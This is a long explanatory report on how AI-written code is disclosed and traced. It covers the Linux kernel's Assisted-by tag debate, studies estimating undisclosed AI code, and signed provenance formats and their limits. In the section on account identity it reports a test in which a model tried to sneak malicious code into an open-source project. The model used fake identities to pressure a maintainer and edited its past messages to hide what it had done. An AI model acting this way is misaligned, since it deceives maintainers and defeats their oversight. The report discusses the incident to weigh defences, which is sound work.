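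The kernel's document also gained a procedure for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, test its fix, and say explicitly if it could not build or test something. It must never send patches or bug reports itself. Parts of this procedure are more informative than the tag, because a reviewer can act on a statement that a fix is untested, whether a person or an AI wrote the fix.

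### The October decision

The Maintainers Summit met again on 8 October 2026, in Prague. By then about 10% of commits had the tag, twice the share in July, but Linux Stans reports that Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. If the same was true of patches, then out of every 100, 10 would have the tag and 80 of the other 90 would also involve AI. A reviewer who saw no tag should then have been nearly 90% sure that AI had helped.

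Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a Not-assisted-by tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said such a tag would actually be handy for deciding whom to spend time helping. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit to using AI and worried that a mandatory tag might scare them away from the tools. Shuah Khan still found the AI tag useful, but attendees agreed to drop it.

Maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches. According to the LWN report that LPAR quotes, the suggestion at the Summit was to put this information in the cover letter instead of the changelog, the message stored with the commit. Ryabitsev had proposed essentially the same thing in August 2025.

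The next day, Levin, who had written the original rule, posted a patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the revised patch would delete the requirement from the documentation and stop the checking script from handling the tag. Kroah-Hartman, who had pleaded for the tag in July, now supported removing it.

Pinchart objected that the kernel project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them, and wanted another way to disclose AI use. On 13 October Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should stop using compilers and write patches in assembler, the low-level code that compilers produce. Torvalds said the project would not make rules against using particular tools, and that contributors should understand what they submit, however they wrote it.

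This is a good argument against a ban, but Pinchart had asked for disclosure. Torvalds's older point, that AI is just another tool, is more relevant. The original rule exempted compilers and editors but let contributors name specialised tools, so the disagreement was over which group AI belongs in. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, whereas a model can choose the algorithm, so reviewers have reason to ask what the model did, at least while contributors vary so much in how well they check its work.

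Torvalds's own practice was closer to Pinchart's position than the reply suggests. The previous day, *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) had reported that a new branch of his kernel code credited Claude Code. The patches aimed to reduce the work the kernel does when many threads read the same file. According to Torvalds's account, relayed in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), the assistant wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under direction, while Torvalds ran the benchmarks. This account is far more useful than "Assisted-by: LLM". A reviewer can see from it, for example, that the same assistant wrote both the code and its tests, so a mistaken assumption could have got into both. Reviewers later found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of parallel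 operations.

#### What contributors must still disclose

Slashdot's headline overstated what had happened. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that several prominent maintainers supported Levin's patch but nobody had merged it yet. Ten days later, Antipov (2026), in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* ("Linux will stop asking whether AI wrote the code"), still described the change as yet to happen. Posch considered it certain to go ahead.

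Levin's patch also leaves in place a second document, the kernel's guidelines on generated content, which cover both AI and older tools. Dave Hansen of Intel had drafted guidelines of this kind for development tools. Hansen, in *[PATCH] Documentation*, described them as restating what the kernel community had expected for years, and summed them up as "show your work" and make the contribution easy to review. During the July argument, Pinchart pointed out that even without the tag, the generated-content document would still ask contributors to disclose tools that generate code. Once merged, Levin's patch will remove the standard label but leave the sign-off rules unchanged, and contributors will still have to explain how they made their patches.

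### What the cover letter keeps and loses

The July and October changes gave up different uses of disclosure.

| Use | Tag naming the model | "Assisted-by: LLM" | Cover letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to review a patch | Shows that AI helped, but not how | Shows that AI helped, but not how | Can explain how |
| Finding one model's commits | Possible for tagged commits | Not possible | Requires searching old e-mails, and works only if they name the model |
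| Finding all AI-assisted commits | Possible for tagged commits | Possible for tagged commits | Requires searching old e-mails |
| Informing people who later use the code | In the history they receive | In the history they receive | Only if they look up the e-mail |

For review, the cover letter is better than either tag because it can explain which parts the model wrote and what the contributor checked, as Hildenbrand wanted. A single patch has no cover letter, but contributors can use a space that Layton noted, where Git leaves comments out of the final commit. Stoakes's objection still holds for busy maintainers, who will have to read a paragraph instead of searching for a tag.

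The October change hurts tracing most, as LPAR complained, but the kernel project had already given up tracing by model in July. It now also loses the cruder search for every commit that any model helped with, which would matter if a court ruled on AI-generated code in general or if researchers wanted to compare defect rates.

The e-mails remain in public archives, and some commits contain a line that identifies the original e-mail, such as the Message-ID in Brauner's patch shortening the tag. An investigator who suspects a commit could use that line to find the e-mail and read what the author disclosed. But finding every commit made with a suspect model would mean searching years of e-mails in which contributors described their tools in whatever words they liked.

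Moving disclosure to the cover letter doesn't make contributors more honest. Someone who left out the tag from shame, or to avoid extra scrutiny, can leave the disclosure out of the cover letter for the same reasons, and Babka's problem of proof remains.

The kernel's experience is weaker evidence against mandatory disclosure than it first appears. The document used the word "should", the checking script didn't recognise the tag at first, few maintainers asked contributors about AI, and one maintainer deleted the tags that people had added. Nobody seriously tried Kroah-Hartman's suggestion of getting people to follow the rule. The kernel's developers did learn that few people use a voluntary label with no agreed purpose, even when they already add several other tags to every patch.

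## How much AI-written code goes undisclosed?

Most AI-written code probably goes undisclosed, though nobody has measured the share directly. Labels are easy to count, but a missing label can mean either that a person wrote the code or that nobody mentioned the AI. Researchers therefore need an estimate of AI use that doesn't depend on disclosure, and every method of making one has serious errors.

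### The kernel's tag counts

The Linux kernel offers an unusually clear series of counts, because its developers used one standard tag.

| Code counted | Date (2026) | Commits | With the AI tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | April | 14,251 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Waiting to join the kernel | April | over 12,000 | 105 | under 0.9% |
| Linux 7.2, first test version | July | not stated | 706 | about 5% |
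| Linux 7.3, up to the seventh test version | October | 18,533 | 1,884 | 10% |

The April figures come from *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026), and the July figures come from a message Corbet sent to the kernel's mailing list. The October count comes from LWN, as reported by Linux Stans. The April and October figures exclude merge commits, which only join branches, but Corbet didn't specify whether the July figures do.

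The share rose about fifty-fold in six months, but AI use surely didn't grow that much. Torvalds had merged the tagging rule only two months before the release of Linux 7.0, so many contributors to that version had probably never heard of the rule. Later counts reflect wider use of both AI and the tag, and they don't separate the two.

These counts are all lower bounds on AI assistance. Some contributors didn't know the rule, others ignored it, and at least one maintainer deleted tags. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* adds that the kernel's guidelines exempt trivial uses of tools, and that a maintainer who cleans up a generated patch by hand doesn't have to mention it.

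The tags are less reliable as counts of AI-written code, because a contributor could also add one when a model had only suggested test cases. AI review further complicates the count, because a person may well write the fix for a bug that a model found. In August 2026, Torvalds called large numbers of late fixes the new normal and said that many came from reviews by AI tools, according to TNW.

### What the Kraishan study counted

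Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, looked across many projects, at 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories (the stores that hold projects' code) between 2023 and 2025. Kraishan searched commit messages for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "ai generated", then sorted the results with 77 text patterns:

| Type | Example | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit | "generated by Copilot" | 4,215 | 29.5% |
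| Implicit credit | "ChatGPT helped" | 142 | 1.0% |
| Mention only | "Adding Copilot support" | 9,260 | 64.8% |
| No AI term | | 683 | 4.8% |

The patterns sorted the commits fairly well, giving the right answer for 91% of the 100 that Kraishan had also labelled by hand.

The selection of commits is a much bigger problem. The abstract reports "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)", the total of the first three rows. But a commit entered the sample only if a search for AI terms returned it, so the 95.2% means that nearly all the search results contained a search term. A developer who used Copilot all day and wrote the commit message "fix restart bug" could not appear in the study. Someone who added Copilot support to a program without using any AI could appear, and would count towards the 95.2%.

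A disclosure rate is the share of all AI commits that are disclosed. The 29.5% figure doesn't measure this, because Kraishan's total leaves out undisclosed AI commits and includes some commits that involved no AI.

Among commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% gave it explicit credit, compared with 9.0% for Copilot, 12.2% for ChatGPT and 8.6% for Cursor, an AI code editor. Kraishan suggests that each tool has its own culture and that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency has influenced Claude's users. Default settings are a simpler explanation. Claude Code writes its own credit line unless the user turns it off, while Microsoft didn't add the equivalent Copilot setting to VS Code until March 2026, after the study had ended.

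Defaults may also explain the study's most optimistic finding, that explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% of AI-mentioning commits in late 2025. Kraishan interprets this as a shift in norms towards transparency. But the rate for Claude stayed between 60% and 77% throughout, and Copilot's had reached only 7.4% by the end, so most of the overall rise probably came from Claude's growing share of the sample. The overall rate also jumped from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, which is very fast for a change in norms.

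Kraishan also compared how other developers responded. Pull requests that explicitly credited an AI tool received 21% more comments than those that only mentioned one, and 38% of their comments contained questions, compared with 31% for the other group. Both effects were small. They don't show what a developer risks by disclosing, because the comparison group consists largely of changes like "Adding Copilot support". Measuring that risk would require comparing how reviewers treat labelled and unlabelled AI code.

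The paper's description of its sample is also inconsistent. Kraishan reports keeping only pre-2023 projects with at least 100 stars, but 92.8% of the commits came from projects with fewer stars, and most came from newer projects. GitHub's search returned at most 1,000 results per term, so the sample can't show how common each tool was.

### Traces and interviews

Researchers can also count the other traces that coding agents leave, unless users have switched them off. But a configuration file doesn't show whether an agent wrote ten lines of a project or all of them, so estimates based on such files measure how many projects use agents, not how much code the agents write.

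*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search of commit records can miss AI use that was disclosed elsewhere. The study covers three years of a graduate course at Cornell Tech in which students built interactive devices, kept their work on GitHub and had to disclose any use of AI. In autumn 2025, 42% of the 60 active repositories had a README (a project's introductory page) that credited an AI tool with a specific piece of work. But the researchers found no AI co-author trailers (lines in a commit message that credit an AI tool as co-author) in any of the 23,065 student commits from the three years, so a search for trailers alone would have detected no AI use.

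The study of the same course is one of the few that have both disclosures and an independent account of what people did. All the student groups that the researchers interviewed in 2023 had used generative AI, mostly more than they had disclosed, but only 36% of that year's active repositories named an AI tool in the README. If the interviewed groups were typical, roughly a third of groups disclosed their use, even though the course required it and teaching assistants graded the READMEs. This is one course with 47 active repositories, and professional developers may have more to lose than students, or different habits.

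Interviews and surveys depend on honest answers, and some developers are embarrassed about using AI. These methods also usually count people instead of code. Airlie's guess that 90% of kernel contributors use AI could be right even if AI wrote far fewer than 90% of their patches, because someone who uses it for one patch in ten still counts as a user.

### Classifiers trained on code style

A classifier can be used to look for AI-written code without relying on developers to disclose it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in Python. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Both functions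 in a pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style.

They then applied it to 31 million functions from GitHub and estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States, 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced for 28%.

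The classifier scored 0.964 on ROC AUC, a standard measure. This means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one 96.4% of the time. The score is good, but it isn't an error rate, which also depends on how high a rating a function needs before the classifier flags it.

Suppose the classifier caught 90% of AI functions and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, which would be plausible for a score this high. If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 functions, it would flag 270 of them plus 70 human functions, or 340 in total. A researcher who knew both error rates could correct the 34% back to 30%:

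```
(0.34 - 0.10) / (0.90 - 0.10) = 0.30
```

But humans would still have written about one in five of the flagged functions, and the correction can't identify which ones. If AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 functions, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. A classifier like this can therefore estimate a national average reasonably well, but a maintainer shouldn't use it to accuse a contributor of hiding AI use.

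A classifier can fail when new models write differently from older ones. Parreira and colleagues searched the students' READMEs for 17 phrases typical of ChatGPT in 2023. The phrases became much more common between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off, although the share of repositories naming AI tools nearly doubled by 2025. The researchers attribute the levelling off to AI companies training newer models to avoid such phrases. The students' code also came to have fewer inline comments and more of the formal descriptions that programmers put at the top of functions.

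Heavy human editing can hide a model's style. Daniotti and colleagues classified whole Python functions, so their method wouldn't transfer easily to a two-line fix in the kernel, which is mostly written in C. Their data also end in 2024, before agents were common.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company builds into a model's output. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model chooses more often from one of them. About half the words in human text fall in the favoured group, so anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting those words and finding a surplus.

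Watermarking works better for essays than for code, where grammar and existing names leave the model few choices. If a short fix contained ten such choices, a human would by chance always pick from the half of the options that the watermark favours in one of every 1,024 fixes. About 18 of 18,533 human-written fixes of that size would therefore look perfectly watermarked. Renaming variables or asking another model to rewrite the code can remove the watermark, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines can turn it off. Watermarks also identify only models whose makers use them, and only people with the key or a detector can check for them.

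### How missing labels distort comparisons

Let *p* be the share of changes that AI wrote and *r* the fraction of those that contributors disclosed. The tagged share is then *p* × *r*. If AI wrote 40% of changes and contributors disclosed a quarter of them, 10% would have a tag, as in Linux 7.3. The numbers here are invented, including the failure rates of 12% for AI changes and 6% for human ones:

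| Per 1,000 changes | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, tagged | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| AI-written, untagged | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Human-written, untagged | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| All untagged | 900 | 72 | 8% |

A third of the untagged changes are AI-written. A researcher who treated every untagged change as human work would compare failure rates of 12% and 8% and report that AI changes failed 1.5 times as often as human ones, when they actually failed twice as often. An investigator who needed to recheck all 400 AI-written changes would find only 100 of them by searching for the tag.

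The tagged share alone doesn't determine how large this distortion is, because many combinations of *p* and *r* give 10%. If AI wrote only 10% of changes and contributors disclosed all of them, there would be no distortion. If AI wrote 90% and contributors disclosed a ninth of those, 11.3% of the untagged changes would fail, and the twofold difference would almost disappear.

The table's figures also depend on disclosed AI work being typical of all AI work. Kicinski thought disclosed work in the kernel was better than average, because careless contributors tended to leave the tag off. Suppose tagged AI changes failed at 8% and untagged AI changes at 13.3%, which keeps the AI average at 12%. All untagged changes, human and AI together, would then fail at 8.4%. The tagged changes would look slightly safer than the rest, even though AI-written code failed twice as often as human code.

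## What can a signed provenance record prove that a commit note cannot?

A signed provenance record can prove who made a claim about a piece of code and that neither the claim nor the code has changed since, but not that the claim was true. A commit trailer doesn't prove who wrote it, because anyone can add, change or delete one. The Apache Software Foundation's draft guidance tells contributors that the commit message is "your word as the committer", and a reader relying on the message has only that word as evidence.

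### Building an attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called the file's digest. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different digest, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest.

A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a message using a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that the message hasn't changed since.

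Developers can already sign whole commits in Git, which protects any trailer in the message. But rebasing or squashing creates new commits, and the old signatures don't carry over. An attestation is a separate signed statement that ties claims to a digest. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a common format, and an attestation for one AI-written file in the infusion pump might look like this:

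```
{
  "_type": "(address of the in-toto Statement format, version 1)",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "src/dose_limit.c",
    "digest": {"sha256": "8d3f...c41a"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "dev.pedigree/ai-authorship/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "authorship": {"kind": "ai-assisted", "humanShare": 0.2},
    "model": "claude-sonnet-4-6",
    "approvedBy": "Dana Reyes"
  }
}
```

- **`_type`** tells software which version of the format to expect.
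- **`subject`** lists the files that the statement covers. The name is optional and the digest is required, because software matches files purely by digest. Renaming the file makes no difference, but changing one character in it breaks the match. A subject can have digests from several hash functions, and a match on any of them is enough, so whoever checks the statement has to refuse weak ones.
- **`predicateType`** identifies the kind of claim. Anyone can define a new kind, and those for AI authorship have come from small projects. The one above is from a draft, *Predicate Specification* (2026), which attaches its claims to commits instead of files.
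- **`predicate`** contains the claims themselves. The draft's three options for "kind" are "human", "ai-assisted" and "ai-autonomous". The field names "model" and "approvedBy" are made up for this example, though the draft does record both facts.

The statement then goes into a signed envelope:

```
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6...",
  "signatures": [{"sig": "MEUCIQ..."}]
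}
```

The payload is the whole statement, encoded as a string of letters and digits, and the payload type specifies how software should read it. The documentation for DevGuard, a software security tool, compares this to a letter in an envelope. The envelope shows who sealed the letter and whether anyone has opened it, regardless of its contents. The signing software would accept a "humanShare" of either 0.2 or 0.9.

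### What SLSA guarantees

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from developers to users. The current version, 1.2, has a Build track, which covers the step that turns source code into an installable package, and a Source track, which covers changes to the source code.

| Level | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
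| Build 0 | Nothing |
| Build 1 | A record of the build exists, but is trivial to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach |
| Source 1 | The project uses version control |
| Source 2 | The history is complete, with tamper-resistant evidence of who changed what and when |
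| Source 3 | The hosting service continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

Neither the build track nor the source track records AI authorship. The build record starts from a finished commit, and *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that in-toto and SLSA don't capture the detailed editing that comes before it. The source track records which account made each change, so if an agent works through Dana Reyes's account, the evidence will name Reyes.

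The source track distinguishes people from software. A "trusted person" is a human whom the organisation allows to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two people required to review changes at Level 4. A "trusted robot" is authorised software whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent probably wouldn't qualify, since any developer can steer one with a prompt. But an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-person review, so even Level 4 doesn't guarantee that two people looked at every line.

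Companies can add AI information to provenance records themselves. SLSA leaves the format of source records to the hosting service and lets organisations define extra properties. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* has a recipe that copies Assisted-by trailers into an extra field of the build record, which other software safely ignores. This preserves the trailers as they were at build time. But the recipe writes an empty list when it finds no trailers, which is as ambiguous as a missing label.

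### Formats for AI-written code

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January, is a draft specification for recording which lines an AI system wrote. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the specification's supporters. Each record lists the files in a change, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the range of lines from each conversation. It labels each range "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and can include the model version and a link to the conversation.

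To trace a line, an investigator uses Git's blame command to find the commit that last changed it, looks up that commit's record, and follows the link for the range that contains the line. The record is much more precise than a trailer, which covers a whole commit.

A valid Agent Trace record can leave out both the model and the commit, and the format has no field for a signature. The format allows a hash of each range of code, to help find code that has moved. The sample records use Murmur3, a fast hash that isn't designed for security, so a match wouldn't prove that nobody had tampered with the code. The specification also looks unfinished, because its sample records write the version as "0.1.0", which its own formal rules don't allow. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported only "early interest" from development teams.

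Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, keeps a similar log. Whenever a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, the agent triggers a small program that marks the lines it just wrote. When the developer commits, Git AI gathers these marks into a git note, an annotation that Git stores beside the commit without changing it. The note for the pump fix might contain:

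```
src/dose_limit.c
  session_1 40-46,48-52
```

Further down, the note lists the agent, the model and the human author for each session, and links to the full conversation. Git AI relies entirely on the agents to report their edits, because it does not try to detect AI code from its style. Another open-source tool, agentdiff, records similar line ranges and signs each record.

### One line through an edit, a rebase and a squash

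In the note above, line 47 is missing from the agent's ranges. Suppose the agent wrote that line to compare the new rate with the stored limit, and the developer then changed ">" to ">=". Git AI marks lines that a developer edits as human-authored, so line 47 counts as human, although the model wrote all but one character. Agent Trace could label it "mixed". An attestation for the file as the agent left it would correctly stop matching, because its claims no longer describe the file.

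When a developer rebases, moving commits onto a newer version of the project, Git creates new commits with new identifiers. Git ties each note to a commit's identifier, so an ordinary note would stay with the old commit. Git AI takes a snapshot of the old attributions, then goes through the new commits in order and matches the lines to their original sessions, according to its version 1.0 announcement. An Agent Trace record would still point to the old commit unless a tool updated it, and the specification leaves this problem to future tools. One workaround is to use Jujutsu, a rival to Git that gives each change an identifier that survives rebasing. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* demonstrates how to use that identifier to find the conversation behind a line of code.

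Finally, a maintainer squashes the agent's commit and the developer's correction into one commit. Git AI merges the notes from both, so the record can still distinguish line 47 from the lines around it, which no trailer in the squashed commit's message could do.

Git AI's records haven't always survived this well in practice. In April 2026, Git AI (2026) announced a fix for rebases that had dropped the notes when a developer resolved conflicts. Git AI's *Changelog* describes later cases where squashes and rebases lost notes or credited the wrong author. The developers have since rewritten this part of the program and now test it with random sequences of Git operations. Renaming a file with `git mv` remains a known gap.

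Signing makes it harder to keep a record attached to code when the commit history is rewritten, because a tool can't update a signed record without signing it again. An attestation tied to a commit doesn't carry over to the new commit that a rebase or squash creates, even if the code is identical. If a tool then signs a new record for the new commit, the new signature is direct evidence of how the tool matched old lines to new ones, but only indirect evidence of what happened in the original session.

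Claims about testing need to expire even sooner than claims about authorship, because a test result for `dose_limit.c` may become wrong when someone changes another file that `dose_limit.c` depends on. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) ties each of an agent's claims to a combined hash of the code the claim covers and everything that code depends on, so a claim that the tests pass expires as soon as any of that code changes.

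### Bills of materials and C2PA

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, such as the libraries it includes. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can list an AI model that ships inside a product, but that is different from a model that wrote some of the product's code. The pump's dose limit function isn't a separate component, so it wouldn't normally have its own entry. A manufacturer could add a comment about AI authorship, but readers would learn no more from it than from a commit trailer.

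C2PA, a standard for signed information about the origin of media files, is more relevant to official documents. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OpenAI embeds C2PA data in images from its DALL·E 3 model. An agency could similarly attach a signed statement to the PDF of a new regulation, disclosing that a model wrote the first draft. A reader could check that the agency made the statement and that the file hadn't changed. But the statement would be lost if someone copied the text into another document, and its accuracy would depend on officials knowing and admitting how they had drafted each part.

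### Errors, omissions, forgeries and stolen keys

A signature does not catch honest errors. If VS Code had signed its false Copilot labels, each false label would have carried a valid signature. Git AI has had the opposite problem of missing AI edits. Updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed how those agents reported their edits, and some AI edits went untracked without warning until Git AI's developers adapted the tool.

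Detailed records do make such errors easier to clean up. Agent Trace has a field for the version of the tool that made the record, and so do the attestations from Patchwork, a small project that logs agents' sessions. A team that learned of a fault in one version could find every record that version made and recheck those commits.

Deliberate omission is harder to deal with. A developer can ask a chatbot in a web browser for the pump fix and paste in the answer. No coding agent makes the edit, so nothing triggers Git AI, and its log will show no AI lines. A company could sign that log, but the signature would prove only that no agent had reported an edit.

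A record can show that AI was absent only if all editing takes place in an environment that records everything and blocks outside AI tools. A manufacturer might accept this for a few critical files, but a developer could still retype code from a phone, so someone would also have to control what developers bring into the room. Git AI's developers advertise that their tool has no keylogger, and most programmers would probably refuse to work with one.

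Signatures help most against forged labels. Anyone can type Reyes's name into a commit trailer, but an outsider can't sign a statement as Reyes without Reyes's private key. Reyes could still sign a false statement, for example by crediting a company-approved model with code that an unapproved model wrote. If the recording tool and the key are both on a developer's own computer, the developer controls everything that goes into the record.

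A signature from the model's provider would be stronger evidence, because the developer couldn't make one. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an early version in which Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its own systems can recognise them later. Outsiders can't check where these blocks came from. Amazon's Bedrock service logs requests to models but doesn't sign individual calls. Even a publicly checkable signature would show only that a model had produced some text, and someone would still have to match that text to the edited file.

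#### Stolen signing credentials

In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a set of popular web-development libraries. All had valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the attack worked in three steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request, and a badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release process also used.
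3. When the release process loaded the cache, the malicious code stole a temporary login token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the build service, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. The build service met SLSA Level 2, but a Level 3 service would have isolated the cache and blocked this attack. In June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to publish at least 32 malicious packages, also with valid SLSA records. Unit 42, a security research team, noted that the certificate was accurate because Red Hat's own system had built the packages.

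In both attacks, the signed records correctly identified the build process but did not show that someone had hijacked it. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended with a "failure" status, so an alert on releases from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. Independent groups can also rebuild a package from the same source and compare the results. AI authorship has no equivalent check, because running the same prompt again often produces different code. Someone who stole the key a company used for its AI records could therefore falsify the recorded history of its code, and nobody could recover the real history by rerunning the prompts.

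### Who is behind an account

A key or account doesn't show whether a person or an AI system is using it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the institute in which a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. When people challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

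Signatures alone wouldn't have exposed these accounts, because a model that can open an account can also create a key for it and sign every message correctly. A tamper-proof log would at least have preserved the original versions of the edited messages. SLSA's two-person rule would also have helped, because it counts only people the organisation has already authorised. New accounts therefore can't approve anything, though somebody still has to check that the authorised people are real.

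Companies can give each agent that works openly its own account and key instead of letting it borrow a developer's. They could then list everything the agent had signed and withdraw its access without locking out a developer. However, *AI Identity* notes that provenance can show where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acted as it did.

### Keeping prompts and session logs

An agent's session log usually gives the fullest explanation of why it wrote something. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, published in June 2026, advises contributors to free and open-source software (FOSS) to keep detailed records of their sessions and archive them as if they were part of the "Corresponding Source", the material that some free-software licences require distributors to supply so that others can rebuild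 and change a program. It also calls full disclosure "a moral imperative" and recommends that the commit log name the system and its version and briefly describe how it helped. The organisation describes these as best practices, not demands.

There is a good argument for treating prompts like source code. If a developer made the pump fix by describing it in English, that description may be the best guide to what the code should do. Logs can also show how much checking took place, which a trailer and most attestations cannot. *Soei* analysed 45 real coding sessions from April to October 2026 and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit.

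The same study shows why publishing logs is risky. Strings that looked like passwords or access keys appeared in 16 of the 45 sessions, and in 1,326 individual records. Some were probably harmless, but one working key could let an attacker in. The sessions also averaged about 2,300 records each (102,233 in total), far more than a reviewer could read for an ordinary change.

Recording prompts also raises privacy problems, because they can include customers' data, half-formed ideas and embarrassing questions. Developers who expect colleagues to read every prompt may move to a private chatbot, leaving the company with less information than before. Git AI keeps sessions out of Git and, on its company platform, lets only the person who created a session read the raw transcript. This protects the developer but could obstruct an investigation after the developer leaves.

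Putting logs into Git history seems a mistake for most projects. Everyone who copies the project gets the full history, and removing a password leaked in a log means replacing every later commit. SLSA allows such removals only for legal or privacy reasons and warns that the effects on other users are almost impossible to estimate.

A link from the commit to a log stored elsewhere avoids most of this, and GitHub already adds one to its cloud agent's commits. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that combines a record of which code an agent produced with a replayable copy of the conversation. A company could also put the log's digest in the signed record for the code and keep the log itself in a private archive. Years later, an investigator with permission to read the log could check that nobody had altered it. The digest wouldn't show that the log was complete, and it would be useless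 if Claude Code had already deleted the log, as it does by default after 30 days.

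## Is AI-written code worse than human-written code?

Maintainers accept pull requests from coding agents less often than those from people on the same projects. It is much less clear whether AI-written code also has more defects, is less secure or is harder to maintain. The largest study of problems in AI-written code does not compare it with human-written code, and fair comparisons are difficult in the studies that do.

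Part of the difficulty is that "worse" can mean several things, and a change can do well on one and badly on another:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | How the infusion pump fix could do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Run the project's tests | The fix breaks a test of the pump's alarm |
| Acceptance | Check whether maintainers merged the pull request | The fix works but duplicates an existing function, so a maintainer rejects it |
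| Defects | Count later bug reports and corrections | The dose limit comes back after a restart but not after a battery change |
| Security | Search for known dangerous patterns | Anyone on the hospital network can overwrite the stored limit |
| Maintenance cost | Measure complexity and later changes | The fix copies the limit into three files, and someone later updates only two |

Passing tests is the least interesting of these for current models. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) take it as established that models can write correct code and ask whether a maintainer would merge it. Tests are also weak evidence when the agent wrote them, as it did for the pump.

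### The problems in 302,579 AI commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for problems that AI tools had introduced into real projects and checked how many were still there later. They found the AI commits in four steps:

1. They searched GitHub's public record of activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for the traces that AI tools leave in Git: account names, author names, e-mail addresses and Co-authored-by trailers. This gave 587,118 candidate repositories.
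2. They kept the 12,770 repositories with at least 100 stars.
3. They searched the full history of each one and kept those with a confirmed AI commit and some code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. This left 6,699.
4. They kept only the five tools with more than 10,000 commits each (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) and dropped commits they couldn't analyse. The final set had 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories.

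Two of the researchers checked 100 of the commits by hand and confirmed the AI label on 99. The other commit's repository had disappeared. But they checked the labels against the same Git records and commit messages that the search had used, so the result shows that the search worked, not that the tool wrote all the code in each commit.

The researchers checked the files before and after each commit with static analysis programs, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. They counted a problem as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

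| Type of problem | Example | Problems | Share | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | Code that catches every error and ignores it | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | Use of a variable that nobody defined | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | A file path that may come from an attacker | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| Any | | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to maintain, though the code may still work. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem, 1.7% a security problem and 0.5% a correctness problem. The share of commits with a problem ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Liu and colleagues caution that such differences may come from how people use the tools.

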